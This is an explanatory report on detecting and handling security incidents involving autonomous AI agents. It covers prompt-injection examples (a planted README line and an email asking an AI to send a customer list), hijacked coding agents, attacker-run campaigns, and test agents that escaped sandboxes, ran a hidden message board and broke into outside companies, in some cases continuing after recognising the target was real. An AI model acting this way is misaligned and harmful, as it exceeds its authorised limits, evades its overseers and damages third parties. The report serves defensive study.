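# Layered detection and response for security incidents involving autonomous AI agents

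## What counts as a security incident involving an AI agent, and how are intrusions normally handled?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. For example, while a chatbot answers a customer's complaint with text, an agent can look up the account, issue a refund and write to the customer, choosing each step as it goes.

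AI agents have created new kinds of security problems. Some attackers direct their own agents against other people's computer systems, while others take over agents that a company has deployed for ordinary work. Sometimes an agent breaks the limits its operator set without being told to. Defenders use several layers of protection, hoping that one will catch what another misses. They watch what agents do, check which agent is acting, set decoys, sort the resulting alerts, cut off agents that misbehave and warn other organisations. In December 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure and called for faster containment, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026).

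### The parts of an agent

An agent is a large language model joined to external tools, data sources, memory and planning software, with privileges that let it act, according to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber-intelligence agency, and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes how these parts work together. A user supplies a goal, and the model or a separate planner splits it into steps and picks an action. A tool carries out the action, the result goes back into the text the model reads, and the loop repeats until the agent meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

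The model chooses the agent's actions, and it is also the part an outsider can most easily influence. It receives both instructions and data as text and does not reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where the model will read them. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding agent asked to find and set up a popular software project. The attacker has added a line to the project's introductory file telling any AI that reads it to download and run a program. If nothing checks the agent's next step, the agent may run the program. Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to treat the model as an untrusted source of code and to assume it may obey any malicious instruction that reaches it.

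Operators exert most of their control through the software around the model, called scaffolding. The scaffolding passes text to the model and runs or refuses the actions the model requests. It is also a natural place to collect telemetry, meaning records of system activity such as logins, tool calls and network connections.

An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line, a payment service or an email account, to turn the model's text output into actions. Each tool widens what the agent can do and gives defenders a place to record or block its actions. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can return arbitrary instructions to the model, so a compromised tool can steer the agent that calls it.

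Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens an agent uses to log in to other systems. The access they grant sets an upper limit on the damage an incident can cause, so security engineers apply "least privilege", giving each account only the access its task requires. A thief who copies an agent's key can act under the agent's name without accessing the model.

Memory carries information from one step or session to the next. An attacker who can write to it can plant instructions that outlast the conversation, so closing the session may not end the attack. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a job. Investigators then need the delegation chain, the record of who authorised an agent and which agent started which, because trust between agents lets one compromise spread to the rest.

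### Three kinds of incident

An *attacker-run agent* is one that a hostile person or group directs against someone else's systems. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group, which it believed to be Chinese and state-sponsored, using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. Agents did 80 to 90% of the work, according to a study by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The organisations under attack cannot narrow such an agent's permissions or read its scaffolding's logs, and they see only the traces it leaves on their own machines. The company that supplies the model may see much more, unless the attackers run a model on their own hardware.

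A *hijacked agent* is a legitimate agent that an attacker has redirected, for example by prompt injection or with stolen credentials. In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, attackers used their targets' own agents to help steal data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case that shows why hijacking is difficult for defenders. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action in them. In this case the victim owns the agent and can shut it off once someone notices the attack.

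In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a *control incident* as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, by which the operator sets the scope of the task or maintains human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. In a footnote, the agencies say that if an agent acts on an attacker's prompt injection, or because somebody deliberately built a hidden trigger into its model, they count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

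In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that fits this definition, an operator tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent disables security updates because they require restarts. Nobody asked for that, and there may be no written rule against it, but the definition also covers implicit limits. It includes actions that don't affect outsiders, and actions during development and testing as well as in use. The agencies call an event a near-miss if it did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. They leave a severity scale to future work, so deciding what counts as "significant" still requires judgement.

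The October 2026 guidance uses the term "SI agents", short for super intelligence, to mean AI agents in the ordinary sense. The agencies define an SI agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act autonomously towards a specified goal. The definition does not require superhuman ability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

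A control incident is also different from a *cybersecurity incident*, the older category. US law defines a cybersecurity incident, in essence, as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or security policy. According to NIST, NSA and CISA, an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both. If a company's agent breaks into someone else's server during a test without being told to, the company has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident. But an agent that makes payments or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident that falls outside the cyber domain.

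The stranger in that example sees an intruder and may be unable to tell whether a criminal sent it. The three kinds of incident differ in who gave the instruction, which is often the last fact investigators establish. The difference may matter little at first, since the intrusion has to be stopped in any case, but it matters a great deal for the repair. If an attacker ran the agent, the victim closes the entry point and looks for anything the attacker left behind. After a hijacking, the owner must also find out how the attacker's instructions reached the agent and replace the agent's credentials. After a control incident, there is no attacker to shut out, and the operator has to assess whether the agent will do the same thing again.

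Official categories are not yet settled. Nelson's slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), sort incidents by whether AI is the victim or target, a deceiver, or a force multiplier for an attacker or defender. Nelson noted that the deceiver role falls outside the working definition NIST shares with CISA. Another set of NIST slides, *AI Incident Management*, separates the institute's planned work on attacks on AI from its planned work on AI misuse and malfunction. Under that division, hijacked agents would roughly fall under attacks, while attacker-run agents and control incidents would fall under misuse and malfunction. NIST's 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update to the institute's general incident response guide as future work.

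### How security teams handle an intrusion

That general guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an *event* as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login attempt or a software update. An *adverse event* is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies. Only some adverse events turn out, on analysis, to be cybersecurity incidents.

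The 2012 edition of the guide described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare then, and teams usually finished handling one in a day or two. By 2025, Nelson and colleagues write, incidents had become frequent and recovery often took weeks or months, so it no longer made sense to wait until an incident was over to learn from it. Their edition uses six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and lessons from any function are used to improve all six. The October 2026 guidance on agents groups its ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

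Suppose an attacker has stolen an accountant's password. The company *prepared* for something like this months earlier by limiting what the accountant's account can reach, making backups, setting its systems to keep logs, and deciding who has the authority to disconnect a machine.

*Detection* begins when the attacker logs in. The company's systems send their logs to a few central servers, where software checks them in two main ways. It looks for signatures, which are known marks of an attack, such as the hash of a malicious file (a short code computed from its contents) or an internet address that criminals have used. Signatures are precise but only catch attacks that somebody has seen before. The software also compares activity with a behavioural baseline, a record of what is normal for a user, machine or agent. This can expose an intruder who uses only a valid password and the company's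 own tools, provided the intruder behaves differently from the accountant. Many companies also install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual laptops and servers for such signs.

When a detector finds a match or a departure from the baseline, it sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's alerts and handles its incidents. Many alerts are false positives, meaning that the activity is harmless. For example, the accountant may be travelling. A detector can also miss a real attack, which is called a false negative. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and Nelson and colleagues recommend tuning it until both reach acceptable levels. The analysts then perform triage, sorting alerts into those to dismiss, investigate or act on at once. Nelson and colleagues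 advise prioritising incidents by factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the attack has progressed and how easily the company could recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival. If the evidence meets criteria the company set beforehand, the team declares an incident.

All this takes time, during which the attacker remains inside. Dwell time is the interval between an intruder's entry and detection. Nelson and colleagues observe that signs of an attack may grow more obvious as it proceeds, but by then its scope and impact may be much larger.

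The *response* centres on containment, which means stopping the incident from spreading. In this case, the team cancels the stolen password, ends open sessions and perhaps cuts a machine off from the network. The team may learn more about the attack if it watches the intruder a little longer before acting. Investigators also look for signs of the intruder on machines that nobody has yet suspected, because a superficial search can leave the attacker at work elsewhere. *Recovery* then restores systems and data. *Reporting*, which Nelson and colleagues place within the response, includes coordinating with everyone involved in the response, formally notifying affected customers and regulators, informing the public, and sharing what the company has learned with other possible targets.

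Much of this routine assumes people have time to read, weigh and decide. Nelson noted in the May 2026 slides that the guide does not assume that defenders use AI.

### The detection-in-depth proposal

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attacker-run agents to make routine intrusion handling harder in three ways. Agents can vary their code and behaviour, so signatures go out of date quickly and baselines become less reliable. Attackers can spread an operation over several AI models and suppliers, so each supplier sees only a fragment. Sophisticated attacks, which used to need skilled people's time, may hit many organisations at once.

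Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose detection-in-depth, a strategy that combines detectors working at different points so that one can catch what another misses. It adapts defence-in-depth, an older security principle which holds that no single barrier suffices. They add that barriers also help against attackers who learn from failure, because every barrier that forces another attempt gives a detector another chance to catch the attacker. They organise the strategy around six questions that defenders need to answer, grouped under three functions.

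| Function | What defenders do | Questions they try to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Generate new signals of agent activity | Is an agent or a human directing this activity? Is the agent staying within its authorised boundaries? |
| Analysis | Interpret the signals and confirm attacks | Is the agent's behaviour malicious? What methods, models and components does the attack use? |
| Coordination | Pool signals across organisations | Is this an isolated incident or part of a campaign? Who is responsible, and under whose authority does the agent act? |

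Three classes of mechanism are meant to provide the answers. Identity mechanisms apply when an agent enters a system or calls a service. The main proposal is the agent identifier (agent ID), a persistent, checkable credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that attackers can forge or avoid such credentials, and that an ID alone cannot show whether an agent has been hijacked.

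Environment mechanisms observe what an agent does inside a network, a cloud platform or a model supplier's service, whatever identity it presents. They include behavioural monitoring and EDR. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add AI systems that help the SOC with triage and honeypots for agents, which are decoy systems with no legitimate users, so any contact with them is suspicious. Evidence from the two classes can reinforce each other. For example, an odd pattern of activity is more informative when the defender can tie it to a known agent and operator. But one organisation's monitoring generally stops at its own boundary.

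Information-sharing mechanisms combine what separate organisations observe, because events that look harmless in one network may form a pattern across many. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for alerts about agents and a new body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, to collect and analyse signals from AI companies, cloud providers and others. They expect weak incentives, privacy rules, legal barriers and gaps in membership to limit the exchange.

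Mittelsteadt and colleagues present all this as a "strategic framing" that should change with the threat, not as a fixed architecture. They set out to address autonomous attacks, including those that use hijacked agents, which agent IDs are partly meant to help expose. A control incident has no attacker to find, and the question that applies most directly is whether the agent is staying within its authorised boundaries.

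## How were real incidents discovered?

Detection-in-depth relies on at least one detector noticing an agent in time. The incidents that became public between August 2025 and December 2026 allow a rough check of whether this happens, because many of them reveal who noticed first, what gave the agent away and how long it had been active. The answers vary widely. One victim caught its intruders within about two and a half days, while others learned of a break-in only when the agent's developer told them.

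### Attacker-run agents

Anthropic, which supplied the model, discovered the espionage campaign of September 2025. The group behind it, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code at stages from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report on the case, lists targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The requests from all the intrusions passed through Anthropic's service, while each target could have seen only the activity on its own systems.

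Critics objected that Anthropic had not substantiated its attribution to the Chinese state or its claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in the attribution, but outsiders cannot check that confidence. The percentage depends on what is counted, since an agent may issue thousands of small commands while a person makes a handful of decisions, such as whom to attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes autonomous operations under human supervision. These objections do not concern how the campaign was discovered, though that also relies on Anthropic's account.

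The intrusions in Mexico became known through the attacker's own files. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker targeted nine federal, state and municipal bodies, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the operation, according to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, examined the part concerning a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. It reviewed more than 350 items, mostly AI-written attack scripts and logs of the attacker's exchanges with the models. The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and produce reports in Spanish.

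The attacker got into the utility's office network in January. Claude then identified an interface for managing industrial equipment as a valuable target and helped plan a route to it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers used Claude AI to identify OT systems*. A utility's own monitoring might pick up a failed attempt to cross from an office network to an industrial one. Anthropic and OpenAI could also see the attacker's requests, but each saw only those sent to its own models. SecurityWeek nevertheless credits Gambit with uncovering the campaign, which by then had run for about two months or more. The role of AI might never have come out if the attacker had guarded those files better.

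Less is public about the attacks that used ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The user states a goal in ordinary language, and agents turn it into commands and run them with little further help. Criminals have used the framework to attack systems without permission. According to the security firm Arete, the FBI issued a notice on 13 November 2026 that describes the methods of these attacks and lists signatures defenders can search for. It remains unclear who noticed the first attacks or how long they had gone on. ARTEX's developer has removed the original code from GitHub, but this doesn't affect copies that people had already downloaded.

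### Hijacked coding agents

In the s1ngularity attack of August 2025, much of the evidence was public from the start. The attackers targeted users of Nx, a tool for managing large software projects. Developers download it millions of times a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Target Popular Nx Build System in First AI-Weaponized Supply Chain Attack* reported that the attackers stole a token for publishing new versions of Nx. Over about four hours, they released versions that contained malware.

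When a developer installed one of these versions, the malware looked for AI coding agents already on the machine and tried to use them in the theft. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* describes how it tried several in turn, including Claude and Gemini. The agents were legitimate programs that the developers had installed themselves, so a detector that looked only for unfamiliar software had little evidence of the attack. The sequence of events was unusual, however, because installing a package rarely involves starting a coding agent and asking it to find secrets.

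The malware then posted what it had collected to public GitHub repositories with names beginning "s1ngularity-repository". This made the theft easy to find, because developers could check their accounts for the name, and GitHub could in principle have noticed many repositories with similar names appearing. But criminals could search for the name too, and Orca Security, a cloud security company, says attackers often find secrets exposed on GitHub in under two minutes. It is unclear who raised the first alarm, although the short publishing window suggests that somebody reacted within hours.

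Removing the packages quickly did not end the incident, because the stolen keys still worked. On 28 and 29 August, an attacker used GitHub tokens leaked in the first phase to make victims' private repositories public, according to *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack*. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a technical blog post, counts 2,180 compromised GitHub accounts and 7,200 exposed repositories across the whole attack. Because the malware also collected keys without the hijacked agents, these totals do not measure how much the agents added.

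### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an unusually full timeline, including several warnings that its staff saw beforehand.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must write a working attack on a vulnerable piece of software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, and switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Agents went looking for the answers. They escaped through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They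 used flaws in the platform and credentials that its users had exposed online to run code in 41 worker processes on its production servers, gain administrator-level access and download four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox, so for OpenAI this was a control incident.

OpenAI first had a chance to notice the problem more than six weeks before the break-in. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, at first to ask for a missing file, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet against the rules.

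On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network for open services. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable, and a second alert followed on 5 July. Responders found an unauthorised user and signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked credentials, deployed a rebuilt version with the known flaws blocked and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

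Both alerts led people to the right system. Responders appear to have treated the first as a noisy test and the second as a compromised server, and neither response treated the agents' behaviour as a problem in itself. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

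Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort its security telemetry, and it detected the intruders through a correlation between several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents were inside for about two and a half days. They got in on Saturday, 11 July, and their last recorded action came on Monday, 13 July, after the security team had cut network access.

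Two and a half days was a long dwell time for an intruder this fast. The agents went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of linked machines that run its services) in less than 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the more detailed timeline that the company published on 27 July. Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority and were not connected while the attack was under way. This fits the company's first account if the decisive correlation came near the end. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

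On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face break-in while investigating other attacks. On 19 July, agents in other test runs were attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with accounts and permissions. Those attacks had not contributed to the break-in, but investigating them led responders to files that agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files. By the time OpenAI asked Hugging Face about them, each company had held part of the explanation for days. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up, and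 had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company did not notice the breach for a week. The gap was nine days if counted from the agents' first access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it could only test this in hindsight. Two other outsiders had some chance of noticing: the storage service, where the agents used a customer's account for several days, and the operator of an online testing application that the agents took over and used as a base.

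### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI made its incident public on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July the reviewers had identified three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything.

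All three incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers. In these "capture the flag" exercises, an agent must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have internet access, and neither company knew.

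The most damaging incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. A real company had the same name as the fictional target, and in four runs the model attacked the real company, taking credentials and accessing a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

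In the remaining case, a detector worked but did not lead to the incident's discovery. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner that checked such packages for malware. The package extracted credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package after about an hour, which protected other users, but the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Anthropic learned what its model had done only from its own review.

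Anthropic's follow-up assessment of 9 September added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for traces such as internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

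The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three for about three months, even though the records had existed all along. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching live would have had time to step in. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring, or a more thorough reading of the logs by either company, could have revealed the problem sooner.

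These can be classed as control incidents because Anthropic clearly meant the attack to stay inside the exercise, and the official definition includes implicit limits. The classification is open to argument because the operator had ordered an attack and the instructions set no limits on where the agent could search. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' own values and judgement). By September, it took a harsher view, concluding that the models had behaved recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real.

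### Meta, Google and the UK's testers

Meta's case became public in early August 2026, when The Information reported that a Meta model had broken into another company during a security test, and Meta then confirmed it, according to Fortune (2026). A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) adds, citing an unnamed source, that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the company's internal systems. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described Meta's statement as brief and vague, and it remains unclear who first noticed the break-in.

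Google's models broke into three companies in May 2026, again during a test that Irregular ran (Willison, 2026). The public heard about four months later, when Google confirmed the break-ins in September, but Google or Irregular may have found out much sooner.

Irregular appears in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and Willison also links it to incidents disclosed by OpenAI. A company that runs tests for several developers could be well placed to give early warning, since a fault in one customer's exercise is a reason to check the others. But at least in Anthropic's case, Irregular missed the same problem its customer did.

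An outside tester did report two further cases. On 3 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, told OpenAI that agents in an evaluation begun on 25 July had gone beyond the permitted scope. It had identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models, according to OpenAI's account of outside testing. The agents' instructions stated which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. This probably made the violations easier to recognise, because a reviewer could compare each action with a written boundary, which Anthropic's exercises lacked. On 4 August the institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given that model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment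 and security efforts* (2026), so the connection alone would not have indicated a problem.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

An incident becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises that an agent was involved and discloses it, or if a journalist finds out. The incidents that never become public probably differ from those that do.

Reports from model suppliers show this bias most clearly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Such a report includes only attackers the supplier caught, so it leaves out those who escaped its notice or ran a model on their own hardware. The Mexican case partly fills the gap because researchers discovered it by another route, but that route is biased towards attackers who lose control of their files.

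The control incidents were also more spread out than their disclosure dates suggest. The break-ins date from January, April, May and July, but the disclosures clustered between July and September 2026. Several came to light together because one disclosure prompted a search, and a developer that has not searched its records has nothing to report.

Known dwell times likely understate how long incidents go unnoticed, because they can be measured only for incidents that someone has discovered. Until August, the longest delay among Anthropic's known incidents was about three months. Finding one more incident raised it to seven months. Breaches that are still undiscovered may have lasted even longer.

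So many control incidents come from tests partly because AI developers keep detailed transcripts of their evaluations and can search them months later. A business that uses an agent to process invoices may keep far fewer records, so control incidents in everyday use are probably under-reported. However, the tests are poor evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday use, because the developers had told the models to attack something and had removed many of the usual safeguards.

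Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, though the later discovery of a missed incident shows how much this rate depends on the quality of the search. There is no comparable figure for how often victims detect break-ins. Hugging Face detected its intruders and the two organisations that Anthropic reached did not, but Hugging Face had AI sorting its telemetry and faced an operation of some 17,600 recorded actions, so the three cases are too different to give a detection rate. The table below therefore shows how incidents come to light but gives little indication of how common each route is.

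| Case and what the agents did | Who noticed first | Signal | Delay | Who else could have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: did most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations | Anthropic, as model supplier | Activity on its own service | Unclear | The targets |
| Mexico: helped an attacker break into public bodies and a water utility | Gambit Security, a third party | The attacker's recovered files | About two months or more | The victims; Anthropic and OpenAI |
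| ARTEX: carried out intrusions for criminals | Unclear | Unclear; the FBI later published signatures | Unclear | Unclear |
| s1ngularity: searched their owners' machines for secrets | Unclear | Stolen secrets visible in public repositories | Probably hours | Developers and their employers; GitHub |
| OpenAI models: escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Correlated signals in its telemetry | At most two and a half days; nine days for OpenAI | OpenAI, which had seen warning signs since May |
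| Anthropic models: broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic, as developer | Search of old test transcripts | Up to about seven months | Irregular; the victims |
| Meta model: broke into one company during a test | Unclear; the press made it public | Unclear | Unclear | Meta; Irregular; the victim |
| Google models: broke into three companies during a test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; public after about four months | Google; Irregular; the victims |
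| UK tests: OpenAI's and other models exceeded their permitted scope | UK AI Security Institute, as tester | Actions outside the permitted scope | At most nine days for the evaluation with OpenAI's model; otherwise unclear | The developers, if they could see the test traffic |

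## What can an agent's actions reveal?

Even when an agent logs in with a valid key, defenders can detect it from what it does next. Its actions may leave records on the machines and networks it touches, in the logs of the organisation that deployed it, and at the company that supplies its model, though few defenders can see all three.

### On the victim's machines and network

Suppose an agent has entered a company's file server with a stolen password and is looking for customer data. The EDR software on the server records each program that runs, which program started it, which files it opens and which outside addresses it contacts. Network sensors record which machines exchange data, when and how much. The login service records which account connected and from where. These records go to a central store. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) advises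 keeping that store on a separate platform, protected from tampering. Otherwise, an intruder who gains administrator access to the server could delete the evidence.

Software then compares the records with signatures, such as those in the FBI's notice on ARTEX, and with the server's behavioural baseline. An agent that uses only the stolen password and the server's own programs may not match any signature. But it can still stand out if a server that normally sends a few documents an hour to the same twenty colleagues starts reading thousands of files and sending data to an address it has never contacted. EDR software also has rules for chains of events that rarely have an innocent explanation, such as a web server opening a command line and then switching off the security software.

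CISA recommends watching for bursts of high-volume activity, disabled security tools and outgoing traffic that is unusual for the system. Outgoing traffic matters because the attack frameworks may connect to outside services while they exploit a flaw or remove data.

This kind of monitoring shows effects, but not the goal somebody gave the agent or the text that led it to act, and it often can't show that an agent was involved. An attacker's agent usually runs on the attacker's own computers, so the victim sees commands arriving and has to guess whether a person or a model chose them.

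Even on a company's own laptops, agents are hard to tell from other software. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, studied agents that employees run without the IT department's approval. A network sensor may detect an encrypted connection to an AI service, but it can't identify which program opened it. It also misses laptops outside the office and models that run on the laptop itself. A list of installed products will not include an agent that is a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

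Detecting agents by their behaviour instead can also flag programs that don't use AI. An agent typically stays connected to a remote service while running commands on the machine. Canale and Soulis tested behaviour-based detection on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three AI components and nine harmless workloads, repeating each test five times. They also built "behavioural twins", copies of the agents that talked to a service with no AI in it. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. Such rules would raise many false alarms on a developer's laptop, because software installers and administrators' scripts behave in much the same way.

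Their own detector added evidence of identity, including a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services and the settings files that agents leave behind. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of its runs. It did much worse with agents that worked only now and then, detecting them in about a third of its scans. Canale and Soulis say their test is too small to rank detectors. The test also involved staff who had no particular wish to hide, so an intruder would probably be harder to find.

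### In the deploying organisation's agent logs

An agent's owner can log the prompts it received, the data it retrieved, the tools it called and the results they returned. Some organisations also keep the model's written reasoning. With these records, an investigator can trace an action back to the web page or email that prompted it, which the victim of somebody else's agent can almost never do. CISA and its partners recommend continuous monitoring of deployed agents, along with strong identity management and limits on what an agent can reach.

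Most permission systems check each tool call separately, and this leaves a gap. Imagine a customer service agent with permission to read incoming email, search customer records, create files and reply to customers. One morning its log contains these entries:

| Time | Tool call | Result | Within permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Read the newest email | A billing complaint, with a line asking any AI assistant to send the full customer list "for verification" | Yes |
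| 09:14:05 | Search customer records, all accounts | 8,412 records | Yes |
| 09:14:09 | Create a spreadsheet | File saved | Yes |
| 09:14:12 | Reply to the sender with the file attached | Email sent | Yes |

An agent can send a company's customer list to a stranger using only actions it has permission to take. Each action may also be common in legitimate work, since answering a complaint often involves looking up a record and attaching a document. A monitor that judges one call at a time therefore has no basis for flagging any of them.

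A monitor that follows the whole sequence can do better. It can mark the email as text from an outsider, detect that the agent then retrieved thousands of records unrelated to the sender, and hold the reply. To do this, it must track where information came from and where it is going. It will also make mistakes. If a sales manager asked the agent to send the same list to a mailing company, the last three entries would look almost identical, and only the prompt would show that someone with authority had made the request.

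Agent logs also have gaps. When an agent runs a script that opens hundreds of files, its log may contain only one line, and the owner needs EDR records to see which files were opened. When an agent passes work to another agent, somebody has to join the two logs. Logs are also of little use if nobody reads them, as Anthropic found when it discovered an incident in transcripts about seven months old.

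A thief who copies an agent's key and uses it elsewhere leaves nothing in the agent's log, though the service that accepts the key will record its use. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes similar attacks, in which attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for secrets belonging to OAuth applications (programs an organisation has authorised to act in its systems). Agents then used the compromised applications to act inside several organisations. Their actions were properly authenticated, so checking the credential alone would have found nothing wrong.

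A complete log is also a risk. It may contain customers' letters, employees' questions and any password the agent read, which would make it very useful to an intruder. Owners therefore have to decide who can read the logs and how long to keep them, knowing that investigators can't search logs that have been deleted.

### At the model provider

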